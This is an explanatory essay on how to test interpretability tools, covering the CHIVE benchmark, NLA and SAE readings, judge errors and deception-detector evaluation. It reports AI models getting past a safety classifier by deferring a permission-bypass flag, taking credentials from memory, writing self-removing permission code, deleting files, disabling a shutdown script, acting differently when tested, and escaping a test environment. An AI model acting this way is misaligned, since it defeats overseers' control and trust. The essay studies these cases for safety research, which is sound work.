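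Later cards show how much the result depends on the strength of the intervention. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic suppressed three directions at 10% of the average size of the model's activations, in 200 audit scenarios. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately with all three, but the quality of the model's output fell. As a control, Anthropic also suppressed directions from irrelevant sentence pairs, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. This also increased misaligned behaviour, though mostly by less, so the whole increase can't be attributed to the loss of awareness.

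For Mythos 5, Anthropic used a tenth of that strength, which hardly affected the quality of the output. Only one direction now clearly reduced the model's remarks about tests and increased misaligned behaviour. It came from prompts about an agent that behaves differently when watched. Behaving differently when watched is not quite the same as recognising a test, so this result is weaker evidence about awareness than it may seem. In the transcripts that changed most, the model often still identified the problem in its reasoning but went ahead anyway. Anthropic takes this as a sign that awareness does more to make the model act on a concern than to make it notice one.

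Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations also seem to distinguish tests from real use in most cases, and Anthropic again reports only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

### A reading followed by several checks

The most thorough investigation in the Mythos 5 card concerns a different kind of awareness. While training a version of the model on coding tasks, researchers noticed that it sometimes seemed to know how its work would be graded. NLA descriptions mentioned a grader even when the model's text did not, and occasionally suggested that the model was writing to please one. When Anthropic checked this with other methods, probe results broadly matched the NLA descriptions, but SAEs did not find the concept.

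The researchers next suppressed directions for grader awareness. The model then less often presented minor decisions as judgement calls, drew attention to its own good conduct, or announced that it had followed the user's instructions. It also earned less reward for its behaviour, but its solutions to the coding tasks stayed largely the same.

Finally, they edited the training prompts to look more like real use. The three habits became less common again, but NLA-measured awareness fell only modestly, so something else about the training prompts must also encourage the habits. Someone who saw only the NLA descriptions, or only the suppression experiment, could easily have concluded that grader awareness fully explained the habits.

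### What a claim about a belief implies

Many conclusions in system cards are about what a model believed. Karvonen and colleagues give the example that "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". This seems to refer to a coding session with an early version of Mythos Preview. The model tried to write a script with a flag that turns off permission checks, and a safety classifier blocked the attempt. The model agreed that the classifier was right. It then planned a script that omitted the flag but left a place to insert it, with a comment telling the user to add it when starting the program.

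The two methods seem to give conflicting results. SAE features related to evasion, secrecy and violating a policy were active while the model wrote out this plan. But a tool that describes activations in words, applied when the classifier first blocked the model, returned phrases such as "deferring the flag to the user is the right call". To reconcile these results, Anthropic proposes that the features reflect the fact that the model was getting round a check, not a belief that this was wrong. That is possible, but someone who had only the features would probably have concluded that the model believed it was doing something wrong.

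Karvonen and colleagues point out that saying the model considered the bypass legitimate is reassuring only because it implies the model would not have attempted it otherwise. If the model would have attempted it anyway, its opinion of the bypass doesn't matter much.

One could test this by restarting the session many times from the moment of the first block and changing the classifier's message. One version would add that the ban covers any script that lets someone insert the flag later, and another would add an irrelevant rule of the same length. Suppose that, in 30 runs of each version, the model attempts the workaround 24 times with the original message, 23 times with the irrelevant rule and 2 times with the wider ban. That would support the reassuring claim. If the model still attempted the workaround in 20 runs with the wider ban, the claim would provide little reassurance. A model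 might also obey the wider ban only to avoid being caught, so a further version could state that ban but add that nothing will check the finished script.

Something similar happened in the original session. The classifier also blocked the workaround, and the model then stopped and wrote a clean script. This fits the reassuring claim, but it happened once, and a model that gives up only when caught would have done the same.

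Researchers could also intervene on the activations, but the results may be hard to interpret. In another session, Mythos Preview lacked the credentials to sign a code change, searched for them, and eventually tried to extract them from another program's memory. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active. Suppressing the feature made the model search less and stick to ordinary methods. Strengthening it also made the model search less, but the model often called the task unsafe and refused. The search rate alone would not have revealed this difference, so researchers also have to read what the altered model writes.

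Anthropic's study of destructive actions, such as deleting files the model wasn't asked to delete, has a better design. Researchers cut off real sessions just before the action and let the model continue. Steering it towards emotions such as "peaceful" made it deliberate less and do more damage. In sessions without steering, directions for positive emotions were also more active before destructive actions than before harmless ones. The two results support each other, and researchers could test a claim about legitimacy in the same way.

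A second example from Karvonen and colleagues is the claim that a model "knew its cleanup code was concealing misbehavior". This apparently refers to a case in which Mythos Preview gave itself extra permissions by adding code to a settings file, and designed the code to remove itself afterwards. The model's stated reason was to keep later comparisons of the files clean, but a tool's output described the step as "cleanup to avoid detection". One could repeat the session with a user who has approved the extra permissions. The model would then have nothing to hide but would still have a reason to keep the comparisons clean, so if it still wrote code that removes itself, its stated reason would become more believable.

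### The missing transcript-only comparison

Three of the four CHIVE researchers work at Anthropic, and their criticism applies to Anthropic's own cards. They note that most of the case studies don't report what someone would have concluded from the transcript alone, so readers can't tell how much the tools added. They suggest that future investigations state which information was visible in the transcript and which came only from a tool.

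In one example from the Mythos 5 card, a writer furious about the model's mistakes swore at it and wished it were real so they could "physically shake" it. The model's reasoning described the complaints as legitimate, while NLA descriptions characterized the user as manipulative and abusive. Anthropic stresses that no such words appear in the conversation. But many people would have called this user abusive after reading the messages, so the NLA may only have described what was already evident from them.

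The grader investigation included a partial comparison, in which a monitor that read only the model's written reasoning flagged far fewer episodes than the NLA did. However, the monitor checked for references to nonexistent instructions, which is narrower than checking whether the model seemed to be writing for a grader. A reader asked to make the broader check might have found more.

Karvonen and colleagues argue that these tools provide evidence about internal states that no other method can obtain. Someone reading a transcript can judge whether the user was abusive, but not whether the model represented the user that way. The behaviours in system cards are also more sophisticated than most of those in CHIVE, where the tools gave no uplift, and may have clearer representations. Investigators can also focus on unusually specific or surprising readings, which may contain more information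 than average ones, although a tool's hallucinations can be specific and surprising too. The researchers still recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as no more than suggestive.

The defence is a convincing reason to keep taking readings, but the comparison is still necessary and would take little work. Before seeing any tool output, someone could read the transcript and write down the most likely reasons for the behaviour. For the search that ended early, they might write "laziness" or "a misunderstanding of the task". The NLA's suggestion about the token budget would then count as a new idea, and editing the counter would show whether it was right.

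## What makes a good test hard to build?

Reading a transcript and writing down the likely causes of a behaviour takes a few minutes. Testing whether a tool improves on those guesses takes much longer, because the designer needs hundreds of questions with reliable answers that the tool can't reach by a shortcut.

### Noise in the measured rates

CHIVE decides whether an edit changed a behaviour by comparing 30 responses to the original prompt with 30 responses to the edited one. A model's responses vary from run to run, so the two rates usually differ a little even when the edit does nothing. The typical size of this chance difference is the standard error:

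SE = √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true rates and *n* is the number of responses to each prompt. If the behaviour occurs half the time with both prompts and *n* = 30, the standard error is √(0.25/30 + 0.25/30) ≈ 0.13, or 13 percentage points. A 15-point change is 1.2 standard errors, so an edit that does nothing will appear to cause a change larger than that about a quarter of the time. A 50-point change is 3.9 standard errors, which would happen by chance about once in 10,000 tries.

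This is why CHIVE, whose claims are about changes of at least 30 points, excludes edits with a measured change between 15 and 50. An edit measured at 35 points might really have changed the rate by only 25. Excluding these edits makes the labels reliable, but it also removes every cause of moderate strength. Detecting a 15-point change as clearly as a 50-point change is detected now would take 30 × (50/15)² ≈ 333 responses to each prompt instead of 30.

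Rare behaviours are even harder to use in a test. Karvonen and colleagues investigated only behaviours that occurred in at least 30% of responses, and even some of those were unusable. A claim that an edit suppresses a behaviour counts as true only if the edit lowers the behaviour's rate by at least 50 points, so the behaviour must occur in at least half of responses before the edit. Completely removing a behaviour that occurs in 30% of responses lowers its rate by only 30 points.

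Many of the behaviours people worry about are rare. If a model sabotages its task in 1% of runs, there is a 74% chance that 30 runs will contain no sabotage. Measuring a fall from 1% to zero as clearly as CHIVE measures a 50-point change would take about 1,500 responses to each prompt. Restarting the model just before the rare action, as Anthropic did in its study of destructive actions, makes the action more common, so fewer responses are needed, but the test no longer covers whatever led the model to that point.

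Many safety tests don't report this kind of uncertainty. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, typically without confidence intervals.

### Why most claims are unusable

Karvonen and colleagues started with the same 4,714 prompts for each target model. Gemma's responses led to 1,408 investigations, which produced 4,433 claims. Fewer than a third of the claims passed all three filters.

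| Claims remaining | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 4,433 | 4,041 | 3,972 |
| After removing vague causes and balancing true and false claims | 1,637 | 1,870 | 1,309 |
| After removing results that did not reproduce | 1,433 | 1,666 | 1,173 |
| After removing confounded edits | 1,294 | 1,497 | 1,076 |

The first filter removes claims about behaviours with vague causes. For example, a model might name the hero of a story Sarah, then Anna after a minor change in wording. The edit changed the name, but nobody could be expected to predict this from what is now known about the model. A judge model rates each proposed cause from 1 (a vague statistical association) to 4 (a concrete mechanism), and the filter keeps claims rated 3 or 4.

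The second filter checks whether the result reproduces. CHIVE describes edits by their purpose, such as "change the athlete to a musician", which can be done in many ways. An agent therefore makes the edit again from the description. About one claim in eight failed this check, presumably because the original result depended on the exact wording.

The third filter removes confounded edits, which change more than one thing. Suppose an investigator tests our recipe model by changing the quantity of tomatoes and also moving them to the end of the ingredient list. If the answer changes, either change could be the cause. Some investigators combine changes on purpose, but in a long transcript it is easy to make an extra one by accident. The judge that looks for these edits isn't given their results, so it can't favour the ones that worked.

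Filtering improves the answer key but makes the test less representative, because it leaves only behaviours with tidy causes. A tool that explained only the untidy ones well would get no credit. The remedy is to score the tools on the unfiltered claims as well. Karvonen and colleagues did this and again found no uplift. They also published both sets, so other researchers can choose stricter filters or none.

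The largest model produced the fewest usable claims. For Qwen3.5-397B, 27% of claims survived, compared with 37% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. On the PETRI scenarios, 580 claims remained for the larger model and 1,196 for the smaller one. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to more capable models having fewer behaviours with a concrete cause. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but if the pattern holds, test items will be scarcest for the models people most want to explain.

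More prompts would help, and they are fairly cheap. An investigation costs about $1.90 in fees for the investigating models: $0.96 for the experiments, $0.75 for checking the explanation and $0.20 for screening. A full run costs about $3,300, or roughly $2.55 for each of Gemma's 1,294 claims, excluding the cost of running Gemma itself. Karvonen and colleagues think one judgement would probably be enough instead of five, which could cut the cost of checking by 80%.

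The human work is harder to reduce. Given only written criteria, the screening model kept choosing dull and repetitive behaviours, so Karvonen and colleagues had to review its choices by hand repeatedly and assemble 185 examples to guide it.

### Tools that can run the answer

CHIVE's tools have read-only access because a predictor that could intervene might run the experiment instead of predicting its result. For example, if asked what the recipe model would do without the tomatoes, such a predictor could erase the tomatoes from the activations and look at the answer.

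This rule excludes steering and activation patching, which are among the best ways to test whether something is a cause. A designer could allow them by giving the investigators with and without the tool the same number of experiments and forbidding both to run the edit in question. The comparison would then show whether an investigator learns more from experiments on activations than from experiments on prompts.

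Read-only access also leaves the highest achievable score unknown. If a tool gives no uplift, it may have missed something, or there may have been nothing more to find. Two results narrow this down a little. When the agent in the second filter repeated each edit, it got the same result about 88% of the time, so even someone who could run the edits would not have matched every label before that filter. On claims with vague causes, the models that Karvonen and colleagues trained to predict their own behaviour did better than Claude Opus 4.8. For Qwen3-8B, the AUROC was 0.848 compared with 0.822, so it was possible to predict those claims better than Opus did from the transcript.

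### Answers in the text or in memory

A tool can also get the right answer without using the activations it is supposed to explain. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) examines two tools, LIT and Patchscopes, that use one language model to describe another's activations. Researchers had tested such tools with questions like which currency a country uses. Li and colleagues asked the same questions of an ordinary model that had only the input text. With Llama 3, this model answered 64% correctly on average, the same as LIT and well above the 38% for Patchscopes. With Ministral, it scored 68%, compared with 61% for LIT and 27% for Patchscopes.

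One experiment used a model trained to reconstruct the input text from the activations. Answering from the reconstructed text worked about as well as LIT on most of the question sets, so a tool might do well just by recovering the text. In another experiment, the describing model had knowledge that the target lacked, and its answers tended to come from its own knowledge.

A text-only baseline, like the one in CHIVE, deals with the first problem. Dealing with the second requires facts that the target has learned and the describing model hasn't, such as those in the invented biographies used to test activation oracles.

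Published findings create a similar problem when the investigator is a language model. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 to explain the parts of six circuits that human researchers had already analysed. One circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The agent ran its own experiments, and its explanations agreed fairly well with the published ones.

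But when Haklay and colleagues asked Claude directly about this circuit, it listed the parts and their functions from memory. Claude's prior knowledge would have been easy to miss, because during the test it never mentioned that it recognised the task, seldom used the original researchers' terms, and didn't reproduce their findings perfectly.

To see how much the agent relied on memory, they mixed its experimental results with a shuffled version:

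result shown = (1 − *α*) × real result + *α* × shuffled result

An agent that worked only from memory would do equally well at any *α*. The tested agent's accuracy barely changed at lower values but fell substantially once *α* was above 0.7, so memory alone can't explain its success. The stable accuracy at lower values is harder to interpret, because the agent may have remembered the answer or may still have detected the pattern despite the noise.

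Claude could also guess the answer. For a circuit that tracks which object is in which box, it proposed something close to the published explanation without running any experiments. A designer can measure both memory and guessing by asking the same model for its explanations before it sees any data, then counting only the improvement. A designer can also use findings newer than the model's training data. Running CHIVE on a new model produces answers that nobody has published, though once released they may enter later models' training data, and an investigator with web access could look them up. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes this problem for benchmarks in general, where a model may recognise the test and find its answer key.

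### Reference explanations that are wrong

Comparing a tool's explanation with one written by experts assumes that the experts were right. One of the six circuits includes an attention head, a part of the network that moves information between tokens, which earlier researchers had labelled a "previous-token head". The agent's experiments did not consistently support this label. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 passages and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases, but an agent that pointed this out would have lost marks.

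Their remedy is to test the explanation against the network. If two heads really do the same job, swapping their weights should make little difference to the model's output. They swap separately the weights that decide which tokens a head attends to and those that decide what information it passes on, then measure how far the model's next-word probabilities move:

distance = ½ × (change after swapping where the heads look + change after swapping what they pass on)

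A good explanation should group together heads that are close by this measure. On a scale from −1 to 1, the experts' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18. On four of the five circuits tested this way, groups that scored higher tended to match the experts' groups better.

This remedy needs no answer key, but it checks only the groups, not their descriptions. If someone relabelled all the previous-token heads "next-token heads", the score would stay the same. Haklay and colleagues present it as a proof of concept that solves only some of the problems they found.

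### Judges that make mistakes

Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of responses, so most of these tests use a language model as the judge. In CHIVE, Claude Sonnet 4.6 decides whether each response shows the behaviour. Suppose a judge misses a share *m* of the responses that show it and wrongly flags a share *f* of those that don't. Then

measured change = (1 − *m* − *f*) × true change

If both error rates are 10%, a true change of 60 points is measured as 48, which falls below CHIVE's threshold. Errors like this make real effects look smaller but don't create false ones.

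An edit to a prompt can change the measured rate of a mistake by making the judge more or less accurate. The judge's question for `randomNum` is whether the response treats the `max` parameter as the top of the range. After the researchers renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, a judge that took the question literally would have answered no every time, because there was no `max`. This probably didn't happen, since the judge still found the mistake in 57% of responses when the parameters were named `upper` and `lower`. But a designer should read some of the responses to each edited prompt to check the judge's answers.

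Judging written explanations is less reliable than judging behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues found that explanations often named a cause close to the tested one but not the same. Long explanations with many guesses could also score well because one guess was right. They got clearer results by using only behaviours with a single definite trigger, such as a particular phrase, and checking whether the explanation mentioned it. In the study by Haklay and colleagues, the judge, GPT-5, had to match each explanation to one of the experts' explanations. One circuit had only two expert explanations, so choosing at random would have been right half the time. GPT-5 also showed signs of having memorised one of the circuits.

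Judges are especially hard to check when the behaviour is rare. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research. A judge model flagged some transcripts as sabotage, but in the subset that people reviewed, every flag was a false alarm. Without confirmed sabotage, the researchers had no positive examples for improving the judge, so they relied on human review. Reviewing only flagged transcripts can't reveal what a judge misses, so people should also read a random sample of the unflagged ones.

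### Scenarios the model may not believe

A test for a deception detector needs examples in which a model is known to be deceiving someone. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't yet have enough of these. One existing scenario casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents. After a security breach, the President asks whether everything is safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that it was, but it also wrote stage directions about its posture and steady voice. It seems to have been writing fiction, so there may have been no intent to deceive for a detector to find.

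Several Google models were asked whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use. Most judged them much less plausible than prompts from real applications, and the larger, newer models generally judged them least plausible. When asked who had probably written the prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered that an AI safety researcher had.

In another case, a user told Gemma that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question would help them build a biological weapon, and asked for one letter only. Gemma often gave a wrong answer and then said it was doing so to disrupt the plan. Someone who looked only at the letter would have labelled this deception. If a test includes examples labelled this way, a good deception detector is marked wrong for not flagging them, and a detector of role-play or refusals is credited with detecting lies.

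Smith and colleagues considered several ways round this. Researchers could use cases where a model writes in its reasoning that it intends to deceive, but a detector might then learn to recognise only deception that the model puts into words. They could fine-tune a model to hold a false belief, but they would still have to check that the model believes it. The most promising options are probably to vary the scenario and see whether the model adapts its story to what the listener knows, and to study agents, whose actions can contradict what they say.

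More realistic surroundings help only up to a point. Souly and colleagues built a close imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. On ordinary coding tasks, the best model could tell the resulting transcripts from real ones only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In sabotage scenarios using the same imitation, the models could still tell that these were more like tests. Souly and colleagues say this may be unavoidable, because the tasks that matter most are ones that models don't yet do in real life. If models start doing those tasks, they may suspect a test in real use too, and the scenarios would become more representative.

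A model's suspicion that it is in a simulation or a test can bias results in either direction. A model that thinks nothing is real may do things it wouldn't otherwise do, while one that thinks someone is testing its alignment may behave unusually well. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) examined models in simulated cybersecurity tasks. In a majority of their runs, most of the models considered whether services such as GitHub were simulated.

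It isn't clear how large these effects are. *The Evaluation Differential* cites an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation made covert misbehaviour more common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), at least one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. Until the size of these effects is settled, the safest approach is to start from real sessions where possible and measure how often the model suspects a test.

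### Getting access to leading models

White-box tools need activations, which developers seldom give to outsiders. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes such access as "currently highly limited" and dependent on what each developer chooses to allow. Outside testers also get little time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) notes that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. A method such as an NLA would be hard to use in that time because someone has to train it separately for each target model.

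Even a serious incident doesn't guarantee outside researchers access to the model involved. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the researchers could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model.

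Most independent tests therefore use open models such as Gemma and Qwen. Tests on leading models come mainly from their developers, who also build many of the interpretability tools. Charnock and colleagues recommend structured access, in which outsiders run some white-box analyses through a controlled interface without receiving the weights.

Partial access to a model's internals may be enough for some questions. Goyal and colleagues trained small classifiers to detect lies by four open models and varied how many layers the classifiers could read. Access to a single hidden layer gave most of the benefit, and reading more layers didn't always help with kinds of lies absent from the training data. But this result is about detecting lies, and a tool that explains the cause of a behaviour may need more access.

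### A checklist for a test designer

1. Before collecting data, decide how large a change counts as an effect, and calculate how many responses are needed to distinguish it from chance.
2. After choosing a behaviour, collect a new set of responses to the original prompt. A behaviour that stood out in the first set may have been unusually common there by luck.
3. Change one thing in each edit, have someone else carry out the edit from its description, and keep the edits that had no effect as false claims.
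4. Publish results with and without the quality filters, and report how many items each filter removed.
5. Give the investigator without the tool the same text, time and number of attempts, and let them question the target model if the investigator with the tool can do so.
6. Ask the investigator for an answer before it sees any tool output, and run the tool on shuffled or unrelated activations to see whether its apparent benefit remains.
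7. Include some cases with nothing to find, so that false alarms cost points.
8. Have people check a random sample of the judge's decisions, including responses it didn't flag, for both the original and edited prompts.
9. For scenarios about deception or sabotage, record how often the model treats the situation as fiction or a test, and report those runs separately.
10. Keep some items private, and make new ones for each generation of models.
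11. Calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole investigations, because several claims from the same investigation are not independent evidence.
12. State which behaviours, tools and models the test leaves out. Yu and colleagues found that only about a third of safety benchmarks document their blind spots.

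## Should methods be tested on ordinary errors or only on safety-relevant behaviour?

Suppose two researchers have a month to test a new interpretability tool. One wants to see whether it can explain why the recipe model gave the quantity of tomatoes when the user asked about flour. The other thinks this would waste the month, because anyone can find the reason by editing the recipe. The second researcher would rather test the tool on a model that gives safe instructions for canning tomatoes, but perhaps only because it detects signs that someone is checking. Explaining that behaviour is more important, but at the end of the month the researchers may not know whether the tool's explanation is correct.

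### Ordinary errors as a proxy

In *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, Karvonen and colleagues accept that doing well on CHIVE is useless in itself, which they think is largely unavoidable for any test with known answers. They use it as a proxy because its questions have the same form as the real ones, where a model did something unusual and someone wants to know why. If a tool helps answer these questions, people may have reason to trust it more where they can't check its answers. If it doesn't help even when the causes are simple and checkable, they consider that "not an encouraging sign for harder-to-check behaviors".

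The main weakness they see is that the proxy is useful only to the extent that the causes prompt edits can test overlap with the causes people use these tools to look for. They expect some overlap, because many of CHIVE's edits change how the model interprets its input, such as which meaning it gives to an ambiguous sentence. Gemma's story about the actor's secret donations may be an example, since it depended on how Gemma interpreted a vague headline.

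Researchers can also use the method on behaviour other than ordinary errors, by telling the screening model to look for flattery or signs of test awareness instead of anything unexpected. In one case that CHIVE investigated, a model helped an employee secretly get round a safety review and legal oversight. The investigation traced this to a line in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that told the model to be "direct, honest, and bold". The behaviour is clearly safety-relevant, yet researchers can test the explanation just by deleting that line.

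### Problems that behaviour doesn't reveal

Samuel Marks supervised the CHIVE research but doesn't think it tests the strongest case for interpretability. Marks calls it a fair test on which the tools could plausibly have helped. For example, few people would guess that Qwen chose *Phineas and Ferb* because it came first in the list, and a tool might have shown that the show's position was unusually salient to the model. The null result lowered Marks's opinion of the tools, but Marks had expected them to be most useful where the answer is structurally difficult to learn from a model's inputs and outputs.

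Standard methods usually work well on problems that people can easily produce and recognise. The recipe model's developers could collect recipes, mark the wrong quantities and train the model on the right ones without learning why it made the mistake. Marks is interested in cases where this approach fails. One is the model that may have behaved well only because it recognised a test. Another is a model that gives dishonest answers whose flaws are too subtle for any reviewer to notice, although the model can detect them.

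In a third case, two models usually give the same answers for different reasons. One bases its answers on its estimate of what is true, and the other on its estimate of what the user believes. Their answers differ only when the user is wrong, and if the user doesn't know the truth, nobody can say which answer is right. Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability comes from overseeing a model's reasoning when no available data isolates the part people care about, and estimates that only about 35% comes from finding problems nobody anticipated.

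Marks gives an example where researchers can measure success. They train a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but every professor in the training data is a man and every nurse is a woman, so the classifier learns to detect gender. The rules forbid the obvious remedy of adding female professors and male nurses, so the researchers instead look for the parts of the network that represent gender and disable them. Someone later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well. Marks accepts that the task was easier than it had seemed, but still thinks very few other methods could even be applied to problems of this kind.

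A commenter doubted that such problems arise in practice, because people willing to put a lot of effort into interpretability could collect the missing data instead. This is a good objection to the biography example, since female professors are easy to find. It is much weaker for a model that recognises tests, because the missing data would have to include a realistic opportunity to cause serious harm.

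Scoring is a more serious difficulty. If behaviour can't settle the question, it can't provide an answer key. The biography task avoids this problem by withholding the informative examples from the people using the tool and saving them for the final test. Google DeepMind's interpretability team suggests a similar rule to imitate a future model whose work is too advanced for people to judge, in which investigators may not read the current model's outputs but may show them to a weaker model. Researchers could apply rules like these to ordinary errors too. This would give them both an answer key and a weak black-box baseline, though the target model still wouldn't be trying to hide anything.

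### A safety task that a simple probe solved

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing SAEs on a task they had chosen for its practical importance. They had put a lot of work into SAEs but couldn't check an SAE's features directly, because nobody has a list of a model's "true" features. They reasoned that if SAEs would eventually be useful for ambitious purposes, they should already make something new possible.

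The task was to detect from a model's activations whether a user was asking for something harmful. Some requests included a jailbreak, which is text designed to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. A harmful request was still labelled harmful even if the jailbreak made the model comply. The researchers also created harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as ones asking how many words a dangerous request contained.

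The researchers trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that the probes hadn't encountered. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in an activation, so it might rely on accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples. Because a sparse probe can use only a few SAE features, the researchers expected it to pick out the concepts that matter and therefore work better on the new datasets.

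Instead, the ordinary probe generalised better than the SAE probes. On Gemma 2 9B, it had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and on new examples of the same kind, and 0.999 on the new datasets. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A sparse probe with about 20 features fitted the training data and worked on similar examples, but was distinctly worse on the new datasets. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

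The SAEs also seemed to lose relevant information. The researchers trained ordinary probes on activations rebuilt by the SAEs and compared them with probes trained on the original activations. The probes trained on rebuilt activations scored only 0.0018 lower on new examples of the same kind, but 0.048 lower on the new datasets, or 0.039 lower with SAEs that had the extra training.

The SAEs helped find a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and it separated them because only the harmless training set contained questions. The researchers corrected this before the main comparison, which presumably helped the ordinary probe too, so the comparison was slightly unfair to the SAEs. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simpler methods could identify such flaws about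 as well.

Smith and colleagues decided to give SAE research lower priority, though they didn't call SAEs useless. They couldn't tell why the sparse probes had performed worse. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The SAEs might also have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them, or they might represent accidental cues just as well as meaningful ones. In hindsight, they weren't sure they should have expected even a perfect SAE to perform better.

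### Marks's objection and the reply

Marks made a similar point in an exchange about the results, arguing that even an SAE that perfectly divided activations into understandable concepts might not produce a better classifier. In Marks's view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on only a few concepts, which is not really a claim about SAEs. The results should therefore lower confidence in interpretability generally, though they come from a task where there was never much reason to expect it to help. Marks would have preferred a test in which people inspect the features and remove those that look irrelevant, because that uses human understanding. Marks counts a probe that only sorts prompts into two groups as a rival to interpretability because it uses no such understanding.

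Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that the decision wasn't based on this experiment alone. SAEs had failed on several practical tasks, researchers had found many defects in them, and their few successes seemed contrived or were limited to discovery. He also defended the task, arguing that if SAEs are justified by their usefulness, they should work on problems people care about, such as detecting harmful requests. He would have accepted a narrow loss, but the size of the gap suggested to him that the SAEs hadn't found the right concept. He agreed that the team could choose much better tasks and asked for suggestions.

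Nanda is right about which method to use as a monitor, since the ordinary probe takes less compute and works better. But Marks seems right that the task was a poor test of what an SAE can explain. People can recognise harmful requests and label thousands of them, which gives a probe trained on those labels an advantage over any unsupervised method. Another commenter made the same objection and suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse after reading part of a prompt.

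A probe can be an excellent monitor for harmful requests without explaining why a model refuses or complies. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda explained that jailbroken models still represent the request as harmful, but the jailbreak stops this from leading to a refusal. A perfect detector of harmful requests would therefore give the same reading in both cases. Nanda also warned that people tend to be too impressed by the 99.9% figure, because few attackers had yet had the chance to try to fool such probes.

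### Safety-relevant doesn't mean hard to see

The harmful-intent task is safety-relevant, but it isn't hard in Marks's sense. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes another such case. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and learned that it would be shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

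This looks like self-preservation, one of the behaviours safety researchers worry about most. The DeepMind team read the model's written reasoning and suspected it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they added a sentence saying that the shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied. They didn't need any white-box tools. Other researchers later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, so this explanation may not hold for every model.

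| | Changing the prompt can test the cause | Changing the prompt can't easily test the cause |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | Gemma misreads `randomNum` because of its parameter names | An honest mistake in work that no reviewer can follow |
| **Safety-relevant** | Gemini disables a shutdown script because its instructions conflict | A model refuses to cause harm, perhaps because it silently recognised a test |

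Marks's argument is about cases that can't be solved by reading the transcript and editing the prompt (the right-hand column), not about safety-relevant behaviour in general (the bottom row). A benchmark made up entirely of deception and sabotage could still consist of cases that anyone could solve that way. CHIVE's result on ordinary errors would apply more directly to such a benchmark than to either case in the right-hand column. So people who want to test tools "only on safety-relevant behaviour" should say whether they care that the behaviour is relevant to safety or that simpler methods can't solve the case.

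### Choosing tasks with a larger goal in mind

Google DeepMind proposes that researchers start with a larger goal, which it calls a North Star, and then find a proxy task that measures progress towards it on current models. For example, if the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, the proxy task might be to suppress this behaviour in a model that already shows it. Success on a good proxy task would convince the researchers that they had made progress towards the goal.

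The team wishes it had worked this way on SAEs. In 2024 it mostly measured how accurately SAEs could reconstruct activations from a given number of features, but nobody knew how accurate an SAE had to be to be useful. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* similarly warns that more accurate reconstruction may not improve performance on the tasks people care about.

A safety-related proxy can mislead too. DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss every lie that a model plans without saying so. The team therefore recommends regularly asking how the proxy task might differ from the real goal.

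DeepMind's position allows methods to be tested on ordinary errors. If a project aims to understand something, the team accepts any falsifiable prediction as a proxy task, even one with no obvious connection to safety, as long as the understanding serves the larger goal. One of its examples is predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour, which is almost exactly what CHIVE tests. But the team would want to know the goal before spending months on mistakes like `randomNum`.

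Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris had called for practical tests two years earlier, in a written discussion with Nanda called *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*. They wanted researchers to use interpretability for something useful and compare it with other methods. They were willing to support a promising method before it could compete, as long as it was eventually compared.

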